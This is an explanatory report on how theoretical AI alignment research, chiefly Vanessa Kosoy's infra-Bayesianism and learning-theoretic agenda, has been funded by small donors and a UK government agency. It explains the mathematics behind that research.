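# Theoretical AI alignment research funded mainly by small donors: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund

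## The funders and the kind of research at issue

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, defined it roughly this way in 2021. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. A smaller group of people do theoretical alignment research, looking for definitions, theorems or conceptual frameworks for making AI systems safe.

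Theoretical alignment research includes mathematical programmes such as infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should act when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world, and the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's broader plan to base alignment on mathematical learning theory. Another is natural abstractions, John Wentworth's hypothesis that many different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts. These programmes have been funded mostly by grants from small funders, chiefly the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the online platform Manifund. The field's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has directly funded little of this work.

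### Theory and experiment

Interpretability is a good example of experimental alignment research. A researcher picks a small structure inside a trained neural network and tries to work out what algorithm it implements. The network already exists, so a second researcher with a copy can check the answer by altering the structure and seeing how the output changes.

Logical uncertainty is one topic in theoretical alignment research. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it knows, and so gives any provable statement a probability of 1. Real computers can't work out every consequence. For example, a digit of pi too far out for any hardware to compute either is a 7 or isn't, but a sensible machine would presumably put the chance near one in ten until it learned more. The hard part is defining "sensible" for logical statements in general,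 and then proving that some procedure meets the definition. In 2016, Open Philanthropy described the task as assigning reasonable probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify.

The link to safety is indirect. An AI system that reasons about its own code, or a successor's, has to form beliefs about computations it cannot finish running, and theorists want to know when to trust those beliefs. The problem does not depend on neural networks or any other particular design, so it belongs to agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that studies mathematically what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. A theorem about a specific training method would count as alignment theory but not agent foundations, and a funder can consistently like one kind of work and doubt the other.

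### Who pays and who decides

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Its salaried staff choose the grants and usually find them through their own research rather than applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

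The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations, and donors then pay for the resulting awards. It began in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who has supplied most of its money since. A changing group of outside evaluators, called recommenders, state how much they value each further dollar to each applicant, and an algorithm (the "S-process") turns their answers into awards. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part that year, and Tallinn was the only funder and could still adjust the final amounts. The median award in that round was about $240,000, the smallest was just under $16,000 and the largest was about $2 million. The SFF is therefore a small funder by total budget, though some of its individual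 awards are large.

The LTFF pooled donations from many people and made much smaller grants, often to individuals. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. Its part-time managers spent most of their working lives on the kind of work they hoped to fund. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, an average of around $42,000 each.

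In *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead gave several reasons for closing the fund. One that directly affects independent theorists is that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, created legal complications out of proportion to their size. The managers preferred to do that kind of grantmaking elsewhere. EA Funds has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head. The *Transformative AI Fund* page on the EA Funds site gives a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000.

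Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023. Applicants post public proposals that anyone can fund, as on a crowdfunding site, and no central committee chooses among them. When it launched its regranting programme, Manifund explained that its staff check only that a grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. In regranting, chosen individuals each get a budget from which they can make grants alone. Manifund (2025) offered each regrantor at least $100,000, for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the first ten regrantors that year included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research. Regranting is better known than the rest of the platform but accounts for only $5.64 million of the $18 million that Manifund has passed to projects.

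### The scale of each funder

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 gives the following estimates of AI safety giving. The mean grant is the year's total divided by the number of grants or, for Manifund, the number of funded projects.

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Mean grant in 2025 | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | about $1.8M | $1B |
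| SFF | $35M | 88 | about $390,000 | $64M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | about $41,000 | $8M |
| LTFF | $1.2M | 20 | about $58,000 | $4M (successor fund) |

Coefficient Giving gave almost ten times as much as the other three together, but the other three made more grants, 252 against 232. For a researcher who needs one salary for one year, the number of people making small grants may matter more than the total amount given.

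Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses, and they don't all measure the same thing. The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists that leave out some very large awards. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. The SFF's $35 million includes some work outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a breakdown posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the AI share at about 86%, or roughly $30 million.

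The LTFF's row is the most misleading of the four about earlier years, because the fund was in decline in 2025. Until 2024 it gave $5–6 million a year across 100 to 200 grants, so theorists who relied on it then were dealing with a considerably larger fund than the table suggests.

The rows also overlap. Open Philanthropy once gave EA Funds $5.03 million, part of it for the LTFF to regrant, and in 2023 the LTFF's chair also worked for Open Philanthropy, as EA Funds disclosed when it set out to separate the two organisations. Moskovitz has joined Tallinn in funding the SFF's 2026 main round, with $29 million coming from Moskovitz and $34 million from Tallinn. So the largest donor's money can reach a theorist without any decision by that donor's staff. None of these totals is for theory alone, since all four funders also pay for experiments, policy work or training.

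### How the division arose

One of Open Philanthropy's early AI grants went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 whose main research programme by then was theoretical work on agent foundations. The 2016 review behind the grant was unusually thorough. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed MIRI's recent papers, and one staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

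Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It thought that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it could support. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

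Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not the research was going well. This could have been an excuse prepared in advance, but if the prediction was correct, a lukewarm review was weak evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

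In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, after a highly regarded machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's "logical induction", a result on logical uncertainty. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical of the research, but it had become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It awarded another $2.65 million over two years in February 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

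In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited alignment proposals for up to $1 million from academics, companies and independent researchers, but only for projects working with deep learning systems. It listed four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. An independent mathematician could apply, but a project in agent foundations fitted none of the four. The call led to $16.6 million in awards in April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022).

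A large alternative source of funding disappeared in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had also run a regranting programme. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's team resigned and warned in an open letter that many grants already committed would probably go unpaid.

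New small channels appeared within a year. Manifund began regranting in 2023, and Lightspeed Grants, a fast funding round backed by Tallinn, organised $9.62 million in awards. Going by the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the SFF also grew, distributing about $18 million in 2022 and nearly $33 million in 2023, not counting Lightspeed's share.

### A judgement against theory, or something else

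The simplest explanation of this history is that the largest funder looked at theory, judged it unpromising and left it to others. The 2016 review supports this, at least for agent foundations as MIRI then practised it, but it is much weaker evidence about programmes that were new or unfinished at the time. The reviewed papers included an early draft by Kosoy, which got very mixed reviews, but that draft was not the later learning-theoretic agenda.

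Grant size could produce the same pattern even if larger funders had no view about theory. EA Funds notes that many institutional funders do not make first grants of around $25,000, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. Such an organisation might pass over a researcher working alone because the grant would be too small, whether the work was theoretical or experimental. It might also give money to smaller funders and expect them to find these researchers.

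Some recent grants fit badly with a general aversion to theory. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment theory. Part of Resolution began with a much smaller grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts that $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors in 2023 started Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Moskovitz's own contributions to the SFF's 2026 round included $166,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network, to which Tallinn gave $37,000. The SFF's evaluators had recommended that project, so Moskovitz's contribution is stronger evidence that he was willing to rely on them than that he had any opinion of agent foundations.

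These explanations have different consequences, so the question can be partly answered. If Coefficient Giving objected to theory in general, it should have turned down theoretical work of every size. If staff time were the obstacle, it should have funded large theoretical organisations but missed individuals. If it objected only to agent foundations, even a well-staffed organisation with a large budget should have found it hard to get a direct grant for that work, while other kinds of theory did well.

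## Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda: what the research tries to prove

Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda belong to agent foundations, the kind of theory that Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016. Vanessa Kosoy leads this work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small group that the SFF has helped to fund. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which someone could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, given clearly stated assumptions.

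Kosoy compares this with computer security. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't stop a user from choosing their birthday as a password, but it narrows the question of security to whether the proof's assumptions hold. She argues that experiments can't do this alone, because without a theory nobody can be confident that a result will carry over to a larger system or a new architecture.

She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Its goals concern only its own observations, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. It also describes the world entirely through its own inputs and outputs, as if it were not part of the physical world. Much of the agenda is an attempt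 to fix these faults. The best-known fix is infra-Bayesianism, which deals with a problem called nonrealizability.

### When the true world is missing from the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis it considers about its environment. As observations come in, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them best. In what learning theorists call the realizable case, the prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability, and the learner's predictions will eventually match what happens, at least while it keeps to the same policy. In the nonrealizable case, the true environment is not among the hypotheses, and this guarantee does not apply.

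Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the problem with coin flips. Suppose a learner assumes that every flip comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it estimates the probability of heads on the next flip as (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this estimate settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best the learner's hypotheses allow.

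Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, sixteen heads. After those 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. The learner makes the same mistake at the end of every run and takes longer to correct it each time.

A longer list of hypotheses would fix this particular case but not the general problem. The agent has to be able to compute with its hypotheses, so none of them can exactly describe a physical world that contains the agent itself and often other agents just as complex. A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to simulate it, and gave an example from graph theory. Kosoy accepted the example but called such cases contrived. She thought it extremely implausible that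 a hypothesis class could be practical to write down and feasible to learn while also containing an exact description of the universe.

That reply is a convincing argument that the problem exists. It is less clear how often the problem does serious harm, since a wrong model can still be a decent approximation, as with the alternating coin.

### Deciding with sets of probabilities

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, presented their answer in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent that can't learn the whole truth about its environment may still learn some of its properties. Kosoy and Appel therefore define a hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that have a certain property.

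In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means the set includes its boundary. Credal sets come from an older field called imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel applied them to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and then generalised them.

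For a coin, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Suppose an agent knows only that the probability of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet pays +1 on heads and −1 on tails, so its expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The expected value ranges from −0.2 when p is 0.4 to +0.4 when p is 0.7.

An infra-Bayesian agent maximises worst-case expected utility, meaning it chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Here the bet's lowest expected value is −0.2 and declining is worth 0, so the agent declines. A Bayesian would instead put a prior over the interval. If its mean is 0.55, the bet's expected value is +0.1 and the Bayesian accepts.

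The infra-Bayesian would also decline the opposite bet, which pays on tails and has a worst case of −0.4. No Bayesian would strictly prefer to decline both bets, because the bets' expected values always add up to zero. The infra-Bayesian would accept the bet on heads if the prize rose above 1.5, because its worst case would then be positive.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why infra-Bayesianism doesn't average over a credal set and use the result as an ordinary prior. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that a computer could reproduce. A credal set can contain every distribution in which the even bits are 0 and leave the odd bits open. Averaging would produce definite predictions for the odd bits too, with no good reason to trust them. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a prior over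 many credal sets and learns which ones fit. The world only has to have a property that one of these sets describes, which is a much weaker requirement than that the prior include a complete description of the world.

Declining a bet makes more sense against an opponent than on a coin. In another of Gelb's examples, a powerful predictor has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It asks one, and the player can refuse to play or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that the bet can't influence the true answer values it at +5 cents. But the predictor asks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one, so the player wins only if they would get both questions right. That happens one time in four, for an average loss of 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set covers every way of choosing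 the question refuses to play.

### Why updating is difficult

Agents also have to revise their beliefs after an observation. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set, which is the obvious method, can make an agent abandon a plan that it was right to make.

Kosoy and Appel show this with a small game. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

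Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. Leaving randomised plans aside, that leaves two serious candidates:

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the agent should therefore plan to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates in the obvious way now sees that "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

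The agent has left out the reward it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That reward added 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the agent includes these amounts, the worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as it was before the flip.

Infradistributions record this missing information. In the form easiest to compute with, an infradistribution is a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. Each pair gives a reward function f the value λE[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ, and the agent uses the lowest value in the set. After an observation, the agent removes from μ the outcomes it has ruled out and adds their expected reward to b. It then rescales the whole set, much as Bayes' rule rescales probabilities to sum to 1. If the set has only one pair, this is ordinary Bayesian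 updating.

The drawback is that an agent's beliefs can no longer be cleanly separated from its goals. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the correct update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

Kosoy and Appel can also handle some problems in which the environment predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave another box containing $1,000. Their credal set allows the predictor to make any prediction, but they stipulate that a false prediction leads to infinite reward. A false prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes only the closed box. The method fails in some versions where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation with zero probability. Adding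 a small amount of randomness fixes those versions, though Kosoy called the fix "a little hacky".

### The 2025 regret bounds

A theory of learning needs more than a decision rule. Learning theorists usually want a bound on regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward it could have collected had it known the true hypothesis from the start. In the infra-Bayesian version, the benchmark is the highest worst-case reward possible under the true hypothesis. If total regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

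*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves such bounds for a broad class of problems. In each round, an agent chooses an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of probability distributions over observations. Nature can pick any distribution from the set, change its choice every round, and react to everything the agent has done. One motivating example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people may respond to the robot in ways that no fixed distribution captures.

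They build on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much reward an agent may have to give up in a round because its observations can't tell the remaining hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy define a version for credal sets, dec(ε), where ε sets how close two hypotheses must be to count as hard to distinguish. Their main bound is:

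Regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how far they overestimate reward, and δ is the probability that those limits fail. The predictions come from a kind of prediction market in which every hypothesis bets. If the market odds stayed wrong, a true hypothesis would keep winning until it held more money than the whole market contains. That is impossible, so the total error has to stay small.

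Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret. Together, the upper and lower bounds determine which problems an agent can learn, meaning that it keeps regret below T raised to some power less than 1. Given a good enough predictor, an agent can learn if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. No algorithm can learn if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The bounds can still differ widely on how fast regret grows. When dec(ε) shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound is around T^(3/4) and the lower bound around T^(1/2).

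For one standard type of reinforcement learning, with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, the new regret bound is about H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). For a million episodes, the factor that depends on T is 1,000 in the new bound, compared with 10,000 in the earlier one. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. One factor of H in the improvement comes from a stricter assumption about rewards.

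This is good evidence that the programme can produce ordinary, checkable learning theory, since the earlier bound came from researchers outside Kosoy's circle who were studying multi-agent learning. It is only indirect evidence about alignment, because the theorems assume a known reward function and specifying what people want is a large part of the alignment problem.

### Results from 2026

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Given a single pair (λμ, b), the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem at every level of predictor accuracy tested.

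Their most informative experiment used two slot-machine arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a 1% chance, when 99% of worlds were risky, had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate was 4%, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian method therefore protected against a bad prior but had no advantage when the prior was correct.

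Kosoy has meanwhile studied computational efficiency in a simpler setting, where a program only predicts the next symbol of a sequence. She wants a predictor that runs efficiently, has a proven limit on its mistakes, and eventually predicts rich classes of patterned sequences almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method behind AIXI, has the guarantees but can't be run on any computer, while deep learning works very well in practice but lacks comparable proofs.

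*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extends the approach to a more expressive measure of complexity, the number of equations needed to specify a sequence. Each equation either fixes one symbol or makes two regularly spaced parts of the sequence equal. For 010101…, three equations are enough: the first symbol is 0, the second is 1, and the sequence equals itself shifted by two places. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to this complexity times the logarithm of the sequence's length.

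*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, September 2026) gives a much faster algorithm for a narrower class of patterns. It is not yet known whether that loss of generality is unavoidable. These predictors take no actions and have no goals, so they are still far from the agents the agenda is about.

### Physicalist superimitation

Kosoy has also proposed a way to turn the theory into an aligned AI, originally called physicalist superimitation and now computational superimitation. A superimitator works out what a person is trying to achieve and pursues it more effectively, whereas an ordinary imitator copies what the person does. After watching a weak chess player, for instance, a superimitator would try to win rather than reproduce the player's blunders.

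According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI would go through each of its hypotheses about the universe. It would:

1. Work out which computations the universe is running, and which of those computations are agents.
2. Find the user among those agents, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one. The user might be the agent with the tightest two-way causal contact with the AI when it starts up, such as someone in the same room who can read its screen.
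3. Infer the user's utility function, using only the user's life before the AI began to influence it. The AI then has no incentive to change the user's goals.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the inferred user's utility in each. These steps define what the AI should optimise but don't provide an algorithm for doing it.

"Physicalist" refers to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory that describes the universe without giving the AI's own inputs and outputs a special place. The user could then be one agent among others inside the AI's model of the world. Kosoy's test for success is that the AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility, judged by the user's own beliefs. No theorem yet shows that superimitation would pass it, and several parts of the argument remain unproved:

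- Behaviour may not reveal goals precisely enough. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's policy would essentially determine its utility function, but in the comments on her overview she agreed with a reader that the conjecture was false as stated. One can change the value of outcomes that the policy never reaches without affecting what the agent does. A repaired version might still hold.
- Exact inference may be possible only for a perfect agent, who would leave the AI nothing to improve. With real people, mistakes about their goals could cancel the benefit of pursuing those goals more competently.
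- The AI's beliefs have to end up close to the user's. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will come to agree, but this conjecture is still informal, and it isn't clear that humans are agents of the required kind.
- The original physicalist theory could not represent a wish that certain computations should not run. Kosoy has since reported a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.
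- Nobody knows a practical algorithm that would approximate the procedure.

Kosoy thinks the case for a theory of agents is much stronger than the case for this protocol. A reviewer who disclosed being married to her argued in the same comments that the theory is far more likely to produce partial tools and warnings than a provably aligned AI. The record so far seems to support that view.

### Objections to the programme

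A worst-case rule can lose a lot of reward when the world is safe. Aryal and colleagues measured this by repeating their slot-machine experiment with only 1% of worlds risky. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was equivalent to 99 unnecessary pulls.

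Appel and Kosoy have a partial answer. An agent with low regret on all its hypotheses must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. In the coin example, suppose the agent sees every flip and has two true hypotheses, "p is between 0.4 and 0.7" and "p is between 0.6 and 0.7". The narrower range guarantees at least 0.2 a round from betting on heads, so an agent with low regret must learn to bet. This works only if someone has included the narrower hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues had treated "safe or risky" as a single unresolved ambiguity, so their agent had no favourable hypothesis to learn. Kosoy also has an unproved conjecture that would derive the worst-case rule from basic axioms.

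Making the algorithms efficient is a harder problem. The algorithm behind the 2025 bounds is inefficient, and the 2026 agent handles only small problems in which its actions have no lasting effect on the environment. Credal sets may help reduce computation. In the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb describes how an agent can merge many detailed states into one coarse state, use a credal set to represent the lost detail, and keep a performance guarantee for the full environment. Kosoy's sequence predictors combine efficiency with proven guarantees, though so far only for passive prediction. Irreversible mistakes are a further obstacle. When an environment contains them, even approximating the best Bayesian plan is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

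The objection closest to Open Philanthropy's in 2016 is that today's AI systems come from deep learning, and none of these theorems is about large neural networks. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already approximate the kind of efficient, general learner she wants to define. In her proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she suggests that a theory of how learners exploit structure in the world might eventually explain why deep learning generalises, or lead to competing algorithms with stronger guarantees. She has given deep learning theory a low priority, partly because academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable without making it safer.

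In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so soon enough. One reviewer of the overview argued that AI systems might do much of the remaining work, and that automated researchers should be solving Kosoy's open problems, among other problems. Another reviewer liked the agenda but expected more from approaches designed around automated research from the start.

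## How the learning-theoretic agenda has been paid for

This kind of research needs no expensive computing. Kosoy's budget for a new colleague consisted of a salary, administration and conference travel. The difficulty has been finding someone to pay the salaries year after year.

Kosoy's connection with MIRI goes back at least to 2016, when one of her drafts was among the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers read. In a funding proposal on Manifund, she writes that she has received money from both MIRI and the LTFF, paid to her and not to her research group. She doesn't give the amounts. Most of the agenda's other funding passed through organisations, which makes it easier to trace.

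### ALTER and the FTX money

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli nonprofit that David Manheim began setting up in 2021. It also works on AI policy, biosecurity and a campaign to iodise Israel's table salt, so a grant to ALTER may not fund mathematics. Kosoy has sat on its board and directs its AI research.

ALTER's first money came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, and from the LTFF itself, which covered Manheim's salary and other start-up costs for six months. By June 2022, ALTER also had two awards from the FTX Future Fund, one to pay for most of its operations over 18 months and the other a regrant to hire a researcher for Kosoy's agenda. It had tentative approval for a large SFF grant too, and expected its money to last through 2024.

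In March 2022 Kosoy advertised a job explaining infra-Bayesianism, and in April she advertised one for a mathematician. By June a researcher had accepted ALTER's offer to work on the agenda. In September Kosoy announced a prize, along with a "fast track" into alignment research at ALTER.

FTX collapsed two months later. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that losing the donation "basically eliminates our runway for future funding" and that ALTER had stopped work on several projects. ALTER eventually settled with the FTX estate by returning everything it had not spent or committed, about two thirds of the initial grant. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* page, which Manheim last edited in May 2024, lists the Future Fund's contribution as $320,000. If that was the initial grant, ALTER kept a little over $100,000.

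The same page lists $423,000 from the SFF and more than $150,000 from EA Funds. Both totals also cover ALTER's other work, so neither shows how much went to Kosoy's programme.

### The 2023 Lightspeed grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $339,900 for ALTER from Lightspeed Grants, the fast round backed by Tallinn. The stated purpose was "General Support", so any amount of the money might have gone to policy or biosecurity.

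ALTER (2023) described the terms more precisely. Lightspeed had given $316,900 specifically for learning theory and mathematical alignment. The other $23,000 was for general expenses first and learning theory second. So about 93% of the award was for the kind of work Kosoy does, and the label in the SFF's table is misleading. (ALTER attributed the $23,000 to the SFF, while the SFF's table counts it as Lightspeed money. Tallinn was the donor in either case.)

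By then some of the work had moved to the United States, where a new project, the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, supported researchers on the agenda. Its fiscal sponsor was Ashgro. A fiscal sponsor receives and manages money for projects without their own charitable status. The project had hired Gergely Szucs by the end of 2023 and Alexander Appel, Kosoy's co-author on infra-Bayesianism, by May 2024. That month, ALTER (2024) noted that MIRI was shifting its focus away from mathematical AI safety.

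When ALTER asked people interested in mathematical alignment to add their names to a list, well over 100 did. Kosoy also opened a track for agent foundations at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and its scholars produced work on infra-Bayesian bargaining and on the running time of simple string-processing machines. Signing the list required no commitment, though, and when Kosoy later proposed hiring a researcher, the first two risks she named were failing to find a suitable person and hiring someone who wasn't skilled enough.

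### A government agency joins in

The largest awards with published amounts probably came from outside the alignment community. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds speculative research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to let AI agents model critical systems and verify mathematically that they behave safely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Kosoy at ALTER, among 22 theory projects. ARIA asked these teams to help define formal languages that people, and later AI systems, could use to write models of the world, safety requirements, and proofs that a controller meets those requirements. It wanted expertise in imprecise probability, which infra-Bayesianism draws on. Kosoy's theory therefore clearly suited the programme, although ARIA wanted a tool for checking particular systems and she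 wants a general theory of agents.

ALTER explained at the end of 2024 that ARIA had contracted with Ashgro, which subcontracted to ALTER, which employed Kosoy. She was the principal investigator and managed the American team. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) records a 12-month grant of £345,117 to Ashgro on 23 September 2024, worth about $460,000 at the time. The entry doesn't name the project, but the grant was Ashgro's only one from the Safeguarded AI programme that quarter and almost certainly funded this project. Only three of the programme's other grants that quarter were larger.

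This came at a good time for ALTER, because the SFF had given it a small speculation grant in 2024 and then nothing in the main round. One evaluator thought Israel was not a priority country, and another found organisations with several priorities harder to assess. By the end of the year, contracts with ARIA and the research institute RAND made up almost all of ALTER's expected income for 2025, so the mathematical research was helping to fund the organisation that hosted it. ALTER could spend the contract income freely, including on lobbying, which nonprofit grants could not cover.

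ARIA's involvement also weakens the argument that administrative difficulties would keep a large funder away. Kosoy's group was tiny, spread across two countries, and had no university department to handle its contracts, but ARIA still funded it through a competitive process, with Ashgro as the contracting party. A funder short of staff time might reasonably decide that such a grant was not worth the effort.

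### CORAL and the proposal that raised nothing

By mid-2025 Kosoy's team had separated from ALTER and become CORAL, though ALTER still helped with administration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for CORAL that year, paid through Ashgro. Evaluators in the round's "Freedom" track accounted for $71,000 of this and those in the main track for $47,000. The other $22,000 came from a calculation that averaged all the evaluators' preferences. The total included a $50,000 speculation grant already awarded to CORAL, so the round added $90,000.

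ALTER was recommended a separate $82,000 in the same round, including a $22,000 matching pledge. This amount does not count toward CORAL's total. ALTER (2025) described its speculation grants from that year as restricted to AI policy.

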